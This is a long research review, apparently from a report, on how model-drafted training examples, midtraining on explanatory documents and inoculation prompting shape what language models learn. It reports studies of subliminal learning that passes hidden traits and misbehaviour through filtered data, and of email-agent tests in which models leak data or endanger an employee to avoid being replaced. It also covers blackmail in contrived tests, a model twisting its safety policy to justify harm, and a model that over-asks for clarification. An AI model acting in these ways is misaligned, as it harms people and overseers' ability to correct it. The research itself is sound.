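Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of repetition in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, with settings that allow a lot of randomness, and used a program to score how similar the replies were in content. Unrelated texts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". A developer who adds a second drafting model may therefore get less variety than expected.

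Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate the problem. Two replies to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score high even when their ideas differ. The researchers compared replies with plainly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated texts implied.

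Schaeffer and colleagues also note that the original study didn't measure how much people vary. Time as a river is one of the oldest metaphors, and people might repeat it too. The nurse and the lawyer make it plausible that human writers would differ more on health advice, but this research doesn't show that they would.

The models still concentrated heavily on one idea. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, 80.5% used a river. A training set drafted this way would mostly contain river metaphors, whether or not people would have relied on them as much.

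### What the trained model picks up

In a 2026 post on teaching Gemini good traits, researchers at Google DeepMind describe how this can go wrong. They wanted Gemini 3 Flash to show "appropriate agency", so they generated examples in which the model asked for clarification when a request was underspecified. The trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable on its own, so a reviewer reading them one by one, as the filter in the health example does, would have had no reason to reject any.

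More than a fifth of the drafted examples opened with a direct verdict on the user's premise, and more than a fifth opened by validating the user's feelings. The researchers removed the examples with one pattern and retrained the model, then did the same for the other. Direct verdicts fell from 52% to 41% of the trained model's replies, and validating openings from 26% to 20%, so removing the examples only partly removed each habit. The models scored about the same on a test of whether they confirmed users' delusions, so that test alone would not have shown the difference.

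Training data written by a language model can also set a model's opinions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same small Llama and Qwen models on one of two popular datasets, either WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, or Alpaca, which contains tasks and replies generated by a language model. Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions. Bhatia and colleagues then asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed.

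Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat made it 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral reply on immigration, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca barely changed its neutrality but made supportive replies 15 points more likely. These shifts match the datasets, where 72.3% of the sampled WildChat replies on the tested topics were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, the model that wrote its replies, which tended to avoid taking sides. The requests in the two datasets also differ, so the study can't separate the writer's influence from that of the questions.

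Preference training afterwards changed little. In the standard sets of preference pairs, the better and worse replies usually took the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone and style, so the shared stance cancelled out, as in the earlier arithmetic on reward models. When the researchers built pairs whose replies took opposite stances, some training methods did shift the models' opinions. Demonstration data also seems to matter most for Google's Gemini models. Google DeepMind found that versions that had only gone through pretraining and demonstration training behaved much like the finished ones on a range of safety tests, though the researchers don't claim this holds for other developers' models.

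Another Google DeepMind experiment from 2026 comes closer to isolating the drafting model's effect, because different models answered the same 10,000 requests. The researchers then trained Gemini 3 Flash's base model on each set of answers. Gemini models sometimes doubt that the year is 2026 and sometimes resort to blackmail in a contrived test. The trained model mostly kept both habits when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers and mostly lost them when other companies' models had. A third trait, expressing distress when repeatedly told it was wrong, depended more on the requests than on which model answered them.

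The researchers also tried filtering out the requests whose answers mentioned a date, about 7% of the total. The confusion about the year remained, apparently because the model still learned it from Gemini's other answers. It largely went away when they kept those requests but replaced Gemini's answers to them with another model's. A developer who disliked the doctor-first opening might likewise find that deleting the replies that have it works less well than rewriting them or getting them from a different writer.

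### Traits that no reader can see

Some traits pass from one model to another without any sign a reader could recognise, unlike a cautious opening, which anyone who reads enough of the drafts can spot. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a second copy of the model, the student, on the numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers trained to misbehave passed on their misbehaviour in the same way.

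The teacher and student in these experiments shared a starting model, and a short calculation shows why that helps. Let the teacher be the student's starting model with a small change Δ to its weights. For any request, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how much each output moves when each weight moves. If training minimises the squared difference between the two outputs, its first step changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and Δ is

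Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the request is about. If the two began from different weights, their outputs would differ for many reasons unrelated to owls, and nothing would guarantee that the student moved in the right direction.

Cloud and colleagues' attempts with independently started models failed, which suggested that a shared start was necessary. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later passed animal preferences through numbers between small models that differed in starting weights, training data, size and design, though the effect was usually much weaker. Among students that ended up with a stronger preference for the animal than any untreated comparison model, the median gain was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same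 model, and 0.8 when they differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found that hidden signals work most reliably within one model.

Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. In their tests with Qwen and Gemma models, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually disappeared when the system prompt differed from the one used in training. Tang and colleagues did produce the effect by training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA isn't always necessary.

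The experiment by Gisler and colleagues is the most relevant to drafted examples, because its data was ordinary prose that had passed a strict check. A GPT-4.1 nano model told to love dolphins paraphrased sentences on unrelated subjects, such as software updates. Another model discarded any paraphrase that was not almost perfectly faithful. A fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19 points more often than one trained on paraphrases by a model with no such instruction. The gain was 18 points even when the original sentences insulted dolphins. For eagles the gain was 11 points, but for owls it was too small to distinguish from chance.

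A filter that compares each draft with a principle can't stop subliminal learning, because it checks only the draft's meaning. The risk for specs depends partly on which model drafts the examples and which model is trained on them. If a developer fine-tunes an update on examples drafted by the previous version, and both come from the same pretrained model, they meet the condition of shared starting weights. If the new model has been pretrained from scratch, the risk is probably much smaller. In Google DeepMind's research, Gemini traits did pass between models with different starting weights, but the researchers took that as evidence that subliminal learning was not the cause.

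### Human drafts and instructions to vary

People leave unstated choices in their examples too. Someone at OpenAI presumably decided how the tobacco plan should open, and the crowdworkers that Parmar and colleagues studied drifted towards the wording of the samples they saw. Variety isn't always an advantage, either. If half of a set of health replies give a dose and half don't, and nothing about the requests explains the difference, the trained model may learn to give doses at random, so two runners with the same knee problem could get different advice. If a developer has decided, with or without public approval, that health replies should include doses, a drafting model can apply that decision across ten thousand examples more consistently than a group of contractors can.

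Developers can also tell a drafting model to vary its output. Kutasov and colleagues asked Claude for more natural user messages and more varied system prompts, and banned seven names it overused, among them Chen, Sarah and Emily. Before it wrote any documents, they had it generate about a hundred document types, then subtypes of each, so that the drafts had different starting points. Writing several documents in one session also helped, because Claude could see what it had already written.

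Rewording a prompt can make a model's replies more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the request for a metaphor, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the replies more varied by most measures. Among replies that could be sorted by idea, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, so some of the added variety may have been in the wording.

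Telling a model to vary its examples works best when the instruction names the features to vary. Anthropic's researchers noticed the repeated names and stock greetings because they stand out. A missing dose is harder to notice, and a general request for variety might produce ten replies that open differently but are all cautious.

No published experiment appears to have tested this on a spec's exemplars. A direct test would need one principle, such as the one on health information, and one set of requests. Two drafting models and a group of people would each write replies, and a reviewer would check all of them against the principle. The researchers would then train a copy of the same model on each set of replies and count how often each copy gave doses or recommended a doctor first. Google DeepMind's swap of answers came close, but those answers came from a general training set and weren't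 based on a principle, and the experiment had no human writers for comparison.

The human group might be the hardest part to arrange. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors from crowdworkers in a small pilot, they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

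## How written reasons change what examples teach

A developer can change what its examples teach without rewriting them, either by first training the model on explanatory documents or by adding an instruction to each training request. Researchers have used both methods to get different behaviour from identical sample replies.

### The cheese experiment

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pretraining on text of all kinds and demonstration training. In this stage, called midtraining, the model learns to continue synthetic documents that discuss its spec and the reasons behind it.

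In Li and colleagues' simplest test, the sample replies expressed preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value cheap, widely available things, because they are attached to American culture, or just because they like cream cheese. Li and colleagues wrote two specs that contained the same preferences but explained them differently, one by affordability and the other by attachment to America. For each spec, they midtrained a copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on documents about that spec, then trained both copies on the same cheese replies.

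The copies then differed on subjects unrelated to cheese. The affordability copy consistently preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the America copy endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese replies showed the values less strongly, so training on the replies strengthened the values.

The size principle gives one way to understand this. Both explanations predict the cheese replies about equally well, so extra replies don't change the relative odds of the two explanations, which the documents set beforehand.

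Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment with six models and got weaker results. They pointed out that documents praising America might make a model more pro-American whether or not it ever trained on cheese replies. To show that the documents change what the replies teach, the documents must have a larger effect when the replies follow. Baines and colleagues therefore measured how strongly each model showed a value under four conditions and calculated

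(documents and replies − replies only) − (documents only − neither)

Six of the twelve results (two values in each of six models) were clearly above zero, one was marginal, and five were too close to zero to distinguish from it. The Llama model scored 0.16 for America and −0.04 for affordability, while Mistral's Nemo model scored 0.01 for America and 0.20 for affordability. Baines and colleagues trained each condition only once, whereas Li and colleagues used four training runs, so chance may explain some of this scatter. The effect seems to exist, but a developer couldn't rely on it for a given value in a given model.

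### Reasons compared with more rules

Li and colleagues also tested midtraining on a more serious problem. In the test scenarios, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it, and it can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. Their spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model that knows only part of a situation shouldn't reason that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The sample replies came from conversations with one request and one reply, which looked nothing like the email scenarios.

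| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor sample replies | 68% | 54% |
| Sample replies that include the model's reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then sample replies | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues tested the models that Li and colleagues had released and got similar figures for the combined method, about 3% and 11%. Midtraining Qwen2.5-32B on the documents before demonstration training also cut the number of examples needed to match demonstration training alone to about a fortieth. But with very many examples, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents, provided the replies included reasoning. Explanations may therefore matter most to developers with few examples.

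Li and colleagues used the same method to compare ways of writing a spec. The choice between explaining reasons, as Anthropic does, and giving rules, as OpenAI does, had been based mainly on argument. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another added the reasons for each rule, and a third split each rule into many sub-rules and was as long as the spec with reasons. Both longer specs led to fewer harmful actions than the rules alone.

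Reasons worked better than sub-rules at reducing one fault, in which a model reinterpreted its own safety policy to justify doing harm. On Qwen2.5-32B, this happened in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with reasons. On Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. This is modest evidence for explaining a spec, since it covers five rules and one kind of harm. It also suggests that a developer who doesn't want to explain its rules can get some of the benefit by making them more detailed.

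### What a few contrary examples do

In the cheese experiment, none of the replies contradicted the documents. To test what happens when some do, Baines and colleagues invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. Some clerks follow a charter, which ranks crews by criteria such as how recently they last had work, and others choose the cheapest crew. The researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about one kind of clerk or the other. They then trained it on 8,192 sample assignments in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew gave the same result.

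The documents determined what the model learned from these examples. In new cases where following the charter meant not choosing the cheapest crew, the model with charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model with price documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the samples (2%) with assignments that went against the documents. The charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the price model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. Yet the charter model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

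The 164 examples probably had such an effect, despite being so few, because the other 8,028 assignments fitted both motives and only these distinguished between them. In the earlier example of 999 short replies and one long one, by contrast, every short reply counted against the long one. So a small share of stray replies matters most where the rest of the set is neutral. For example, a developer might explain in documents that health replies should give doses, and then train on examples that mostly aren't about medicine. If the few that are about medicine leave out the dose, they might outweigh the documents.

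The email scenarios gave a less extreme result. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the sample replies with ones that broke the spec, harmful actions by Qwen2.5-32B rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model trained on the same replies without the documents. When they replaced 20%, the model was as harmful as one trained on neither documents nor sample replies, but still less harmful than one trained on the replies alone.

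Models also learned rules less well from documents when no sample reply demonstrated them. The charter had seven clauses, and in one experiment the sample assignments demonstrated only five. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time with charter documents and 19% without. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, followed them 37% of the time with the documents and 26% without. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked cases for the two clauses with general descriptions. Some of the apparent learning from explanations may therefore come from examples inside the documents.

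### Why OpenAI got a different result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a mostly negative result in March 2026, two months before the cheese experiment. In June, Google DeepMind tried midtraining on Gemini 3 Flash as part of the work that produced the over-cautious model, which asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?" The studies used different documents and different training afterward.

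| | Li and colleagues | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama and Qwen, 8 to 32 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Documents | Discussions of a spec and its reasons | Fictional AIs choosing to behave well or badly | Descriptions of Gemini showing chosen traits |
| Later training | Sample replies that follow the spec | Mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks | Sample replies that show the traits |
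| Result | Far fewer harmful actions | No clear effect on agents | Gains on most safety tests |

OpenAI midtrained one copy of its model on about 230,000 documents in which AIs behaved well, another on the same number in which AIs behaved badly, and left a third copy without midtraining. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. On most tests of ordinary conversation, the copies trained on good and bad behaviour scored about the same, and on tests of agents all three were indistinguishable on average. On one conversation benchmark, the copy trained on bad behaviour behaved better than the one trained on good behaviour. OpenAI suggested that documents of either kind might make alignment more prominent in the model.

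OpenAI's result is weak evidence against the cheese result, because OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so its later training contained no sample replies about good conduct for the documents to explain. Li and colleagues also found that documents alone did far worse than the combined method on the email scenarios. But OpenAI's result suggests that a model that learns a spec from documents may not keep it through heavy training on other tasks.

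Baines and colleagues saw some of the same fading. With ordinary demonstration training on a Gemma 4 model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points. The gain was only 8 points when they used reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous assignments without letting the model reason first. Models that did reason sometimes quoted phrases from the charter documents and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. But Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of documents about Claude's constitution could last through later reinforcement learning.

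The Gemini researchers found that sample replies improved the model on all four of their safety tests. Midtraining improved it on most, often adding to the gain from the replies, but they got it to work only after weeks of failed attempts, many of which damaged the model's general abilities. Their early models could list the intended traits when asked but didn't reliably show them in conversation, much as the charter model kept endorsing a charter it had stopped following.

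The document that worked best for Gemini also explained how to weigh one trait against another and when not to show a trait. The researchers suspect this matters because if every situation in a set of documents calls for a trait, the model learns to always show it. They didn't test this explanation separately, but it would fit their clarification problem, since an example in which the model asks a question can't show when not to ask.

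### Examples that fit two rules

Developers can also put the explanation in the prompt, where it affects the model without any training. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) studied this with two versions of GPT-3 in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. In one test, they showed the model 16 labelled reviews. Every positive review was about a film and every negative one was about a restaurant, so the labels could stand for either the opinion or the subject. They then gave it reviews that broke this pattern, such as a positive review of a restaurant.

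Both versions strongly preferred to label by opinion. In other tests, Si and colleagues paired the obvious rule with a less obvious one, such as the length of the text or its final punctuation mark. The version trained to follow instructions used the less obvious rule in about 31% of cases. An instruction to use that rule raised the rate to 55%, and a stock explanation after each example, stating which feature decided the label, raised it to 64%. Replacing half the examples with ones that fitted only the less obvious rule raised it to 52%. An instruction did not help the version without this training.

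The results depended heavily on which feature the model was told to use. In one task, the obvious rule was to label by whether one sentence followed from another. An instruction to label by the source of the text instead (government documents or fiction) raised the model's use of source from 29% to 71%. An instruction to label by length raised its use of length only from 27% to 34%, although explanations beside each example raised it to 54%. An instruction to label by how many words the sentences shared made the model slightly less likely to do so.

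These models are several years old, and length here determined a label, not how long a reply should be. Newer models follow instructions better, though Camassa and Shiller's tests show that contrary examples can still override them. A model's prior probably still matters, and an explanation beside each example can probably still work better than one general instruction. OpenAI's note on the violating tobacco reply is such an explanation. A grader who reads it next to the reply is more likely to see what the reply illustrates than one who sees only the section heading.

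### Naming the unwanted feature

Inoculation prompting works almost the other way round. The developer adds an instruction to the training request to produce the unwanted feature, then removes that instruction when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. With no added instruction, the trained model also answered unrelated requests in Spanish and in capitals. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost always answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitals.

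The loss used in demonstration training helps explain this. Suppose the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 when the question is in English. That word adds 4.6 to the loss, and training pushes the model hard towards Spanish. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.9, the word adds only 0.1, and training teaches the model little about Spanish. The capitals are still unexpected, so the model learns them. Tan and colleagues propose much the same explanation, which fits their finding that irrelevant instructions had little effect.

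A separate paper with the same main title, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, offers a rough formula for the size of the effect:

change in the feature = k × (level in the sample replies − level the untrained model reaches when asked for it)

Here k measures how well training with the instruction carries over to use without it. Suppose a model's replies score 20 out of 100 for brevity and the sample replies score 80. Ordinary training would raise the model's score to about 80. If the untrained model already scores 75 when asked to be brief, and k is 1, training with that instruction raises its score without the instruction only from 20 to 25. Wichers and colleagues estimated k for 32 combinations of instruction and trait, and it was usually close to 1. The formula also predicts that if the instruction makes the untrained model score higher than the sample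 replies, training will push the model below its starting point, which they also observed.

The researchers tested the method on style by training GPT-4.1 mini on replies that were both playful and brief. When the training requests included an instruction to be brief, the model learned almost as much playfulness as in ordinary training and almost none of the brevity. The method failed when the replies were empathetic and playful and the researchers wanted the model to learn only the empathy. Asking for playfulness kept the model from learning either trait, probably because playful replies tend to be empathetic.

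In another experiment, the sample replies praised users and confirmed their correct answers to maths problems, and the trained model learned to agree with wrong answers too. Adding instructions to praise the user during training reduced the praise but not the agreement, while instructions saying that the user was right reduced the agreement. The effect of wording would be hard to predict, since "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

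*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. The technique's main weakness is that a user can bring back the unwanted behaviour by typing the instruction used in training. In Africa and Holmes's main tests, models trained with a standard version gave misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time when given that instruction. Replacing it with an invented token that users can't type cut the rate to 8% at most. However, one of the three models also partly lost a harmless habit they wanted to keep, adding historical background.

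For most unstated choices, this weakness would be an advantage, because a developer that doesn't want short replies by default still wants the model to write one when a user asks. But related requests might also trigger the habit, which would be a problem. Africa and Holmes cite a finding that sentences worded like the training instruction can bring back a trait even when they mean the opposite, so a user who wrote "you don't always have to be brief" might get a brief reply.

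### Whether text can control style

The documents in the midtraining studies explained values, rules and safe conduct, but the models still mostly picked up the style of the sample replies. The clearest example is in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, where O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents saying that AIs give dangerous advice only in a specially marked context. They then trained it on dangerous advice in that context, written in German, in capitals, in verse or in Shakespearean English. Outside the context, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that wasn't trained on the documents, but it still wrote in the style of its examples to varying degrees. Plain inoculation prompting worked at least as well, and the results didn't hold up reliably on a smaller and a larger model from the same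 family.

O'Brien and colleagues wanted this result, since the styles stood for harmless things worth learning. For a developer worried about unstated choices, it means explaining a principle about honesty or harm probably won't stop a model from copying the length and tone of the replies. Google DeepMind noted that midtraining can teach good behaviour without the formatting habits of chat examples, but its model also trained on chat examples and picked up those habits from them.

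Baines and colleagues came closest to testing documents that explain a form of writing. They invented a version of Python with eight odd conventions, such as ending each line with two semicolons and writing "AND" in capitals, and midtrained models on documents about it. They then trained the models on sample programs that used only four of the conventions. GLM-4.5-Air used the other four in 75% of test cases before this training and 50% after 1,024 sample programs, while a smaller Gemma model fell from 48% to 9%. Training on the programs weakened the conventions they left out, even though the programs didn't contradict the documents. If prose style behaves like this, a document explaining why replies should vary in length would lose influence as the model trained on replies of a single length.

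Naming a stylistic feature in the training request is the best-supported way to limit what an example teaches, and it can work quite well when the feature is easy to describe and separate from the example's point. The apology in the copyright refusals is probably such a feature. If a developer added "begin with an apology" to each training request, the model should learn to refuse without learning to apologize every time. Length in OpenAI's dizziness example would be harder to separate. The better reply is long because it covers possible causes and when to see a doctor, and a model asked for a long reply would probably include those things anyway. Asking for length could therefore stop the model from learning the thoroughness that OpenAI wanted to teach, much as asking for playfulness blocked the empathy.

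## How to find and test unstated choices

Someone has to notice an unwanted feature before a developer can name it in training requests or rewrite the replies that have it. Rereading the exemplars is a poor way to notice it, because people see the point being illustrated and skim the rest. The five steps below start with the choices a principle leaves open and end with an experiment on the exemplars. Researchers have tried each step separately, mostly on large training sets, but no published study appears to have applied all five to one spec.

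| Step | What it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the open choices | The principle, a set of requests, several models | Features on which compliant replies differ |
| 2. Measure what the exemplars settle | Replies to the same requests with and without the exemplars | The uncertainty removed for each feature |
| 3. Recover unwritten rules | The finished training set | Rules in plain words that fit the data |
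| 4. Predict the shift | The training set and a model's internal activity | Traits that training will probably raise or lower |
| 5. Swap one feature | Two sets of exemplars that differ in one feature | Evidence that the feature caused the change, or didn't |

### Listing the open choices

A developer can find what a principle leaves open by having several models answer the same requests with only that principle to guide them. If the replies differ but all comply, the principle doesn't determine which one to give.

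Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did something similar on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had models write requests that forced a trade-off between the two values in each pair. One request asks for a paragraph, with no caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Twelve models from four companies, used as released, answered the requests.

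For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible replies, from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). The researchers used this scale to score the twelve models' replies. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores and counted 1.5 or more as high. If six models scored 1 and six scored 5, the standard deviation would be about 2. More than 70,000 of some 300,000 distinct requests divided the models substantially.

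Zhang and colleagues then gave three judge models the full text of OpenAI's Spec and asked whether replies from five OpenAI models complied. The judges faulted all five replies on 0.7% of requests where the five models largely agreed, and on 9.7% of requests where the models disagreed most. Disagreement between models is therefore a fairly good sign of a problem in the Spec's text.

Cases where every reply passed are more useful for finding open choices. In one, a user wanted instructions for making self-defence tools, and all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to build a gun from household items. Only some also suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges passed every reply, so offering alternatives was an open choice.

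Disagreement between judges is worth recording too. Any two of the three judges agreed on 68% to 77% of replies, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One reply explained a simplified version of how banks score loan applications without saying that it wasn't professional financial advice. Both OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet had read the same Spec, but o3 failed the reply for the missing disclaimer and Claude 4 Sonnet passed it.

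This step misses any choice that all the models make the same way. If every model sends the runner with a sore knee to a doctor first, nobody will notice that the principle allowed other replies. To find such choices, a developer can also ask people to write replies, or ask a model for a reply that follows the principle but differs as much as possible from its first one.

For *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected requirements from published prompts, from a model asked to imagine what could go wrong, and from a model's analysis of real mistakes. They kept those that at least one of three people thought important, which left 60 requirements across three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt then included only 10 of the 20 requirements for its task.

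In 41.1% of cases, models met an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time anyway. They did best on format (70.7%) and worst on requirements that apply only in some situations (22.9%), such as warning a traveller about the weather. But these defaults were unstable across model versions. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. A developer would therefore need to repeat the first step for each new model, even if the principle stayed the same.

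Writing every choice into the prompt is a poor remedy. When Yang and colleagues stated more requirements, the models' performance on them fell by up to 19%. Programs that tuned the prompts against the list of requirements did 4.8% better on average than the baselines, and the one that chose which requirements to state could also shorten the prompts by 43%.

### Measuring what the exemplars settle

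The next step is to estimate, for each feature on the list, how much the exemplars narrow it. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, is a convenient way to do this. If a feature takes each of its possible values with probability p, its entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Let A be the feature, P the principle and E the exemplars. The amount the exemplars settle is

H(A|P) − H(A|P,E)

which is the uncertainty about the feature given the principle alone, minus the uncertainty that remains once the exemplars are added.

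Suppose a model answers the runner's question about ibuprofen 100 times with only the invented principle on health information in its prompt. If 50 replies open by recommending a doctor, the uncertainty about whether a reply will open that way is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. With the exemplars added, 5 replies in 100 open that way, and the uncertainty falls to −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95, or about 0.29 bits. The exemplars therefore remove about 0.71 bits of uncertainty on a point that the principle doesn't mention.

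The figure needs the underlying percentages beside it, because it has no direction. If 95 replies had opened with the doctor, the exemplars would also have settled 0.71 bits. A complete reversal can even look like no effect. If the share went from 90% to 10%, the uncertainty would be 0.47 bits both times, and the difference zero. A related measure, relative entropy, catches this:

Σ p(after) × log₂ [p(after) / p(before)]

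It gives 0.71 bits for the change from 50% to 5%, and about 2.5 bits for the reversal. The ordinary difference can also be negative, when examples make replies more varied than the principle alone did. A developer that wants its model to adapt to the user may welcome this.

With 100 replies, an observed 5% is compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 11%, so the exemplars may have removed anywhere from 0.5 to 0.85 bits of uncertainty. Mixing different kinds of requests causes a larger error. Suppose half the requests are about chest pain, where the model always recommends a doctor, and half are about blisters, where it never does. The overall share is 50%, which looks like 1 bit of uncertainty, although there was none for any single request. The developer should therefore calculate the uncertainty for each request separately and average the results. It also can't simply add up the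 bits for several features, because if doctor-first replies are also longer, the same change would count twice.

A test that puts the exemplars in the prompt may understate the effect that training on them would have on unstated choices. In the trivia experiment described earlier, training narrowed the range of answer lengths far more than examples in the prompt did.

### Recovering unwritten rules from the data

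Both of these steps require someone to have thought of the feature first. The alternative is to start from the data and look for rules that would explain it. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) does this for preference pairs. Constitutional AI uses written principles to judge replies, and the inverse method works backwards from the judgments to the principles.

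For each pair, a language model suggests rules that would explain why one reply was chosen. A program groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining rule to all the pairs, and the program discards rules that predict the choices badly or apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. The best few rules form the recovered constitution. To test it, Findeis and colleagues gave it to a model and counted how many of the original choices the model reproduced.

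The first tests used made-up data with known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, and the recovered rules often closely matched the real ones. A harder test used 648 pairs judged by people, with every choice reversed so that the data contradicted what models usually prefer. GPT-4o agreed with 61% of the reversed choices when given rules recovered from half the pairs, and with 34% without them.

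The researchers also looked for rules that nobody would want to have taught. The rule "select the response that is overly lengthy" predicted the human choice about 57% of the time on two of three large datasets, and 52% of the time on the third, little better than chance. A preference for numbered lists applied to only 12% of the pairs in that dataset, but it predicted 73% of the choices among them.

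Findeis and colleagues doubt that the annotators consciously chose padding, and they stress that their rules show only correlation. Several constitutions can fit the same choices equally well. For a pair like OpenAI's dizziness example, recovering rules from the data can suggest both length and thoroughness as reasons for the choice but can't distinguish between them.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) separated the features that differ between the two replies in a pair from those that predict which reply wins. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted one list from the other, and trained a small network called a sparse autoencoder to describe the difference with a few features from a set of 32. A language model put each feature into words. They then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance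 of winning, controlling for length. With about four features per pair, they achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over chance in predicting the winner.

The preferences varied widely between datasets. On LMArena, where the public votes between chatbots' replies, a reply was 19 percentage points more likely to win if it used headings, lists and bold type, and 31 points less likely if it refused. In HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset, expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered a reply's chance of winning by 14 points, so a developer that trained on it under a principle of honesty about doubt would teach nearly the opposite. Jokes helped a reply on Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF.

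A developer can list the features that differ within pairs before paying annotators, because this step doesn't require any votes. For exemplars that have no worse reply, the developer could pair each one with a reply that the same model wrote from the principle alone. Features that differ in the same direction across most of the pairs would be good candidates for unstated choices.

People still have to read the pairs behind each feature. In one dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a reply's chance of winning by 34 points. Movva and colleagues found that the replies had mostly brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant. The result may not mean that the annotators cared little about the environment, since three quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

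They also tested whether one of their features, voters' preference for unsafe content over refusals, affected training. Inverse constitutional AI had missed this preference. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs that showed it most strongly and trained a small reward model on the result. The model's accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and its other scores held steady.

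### Predicting what training will change

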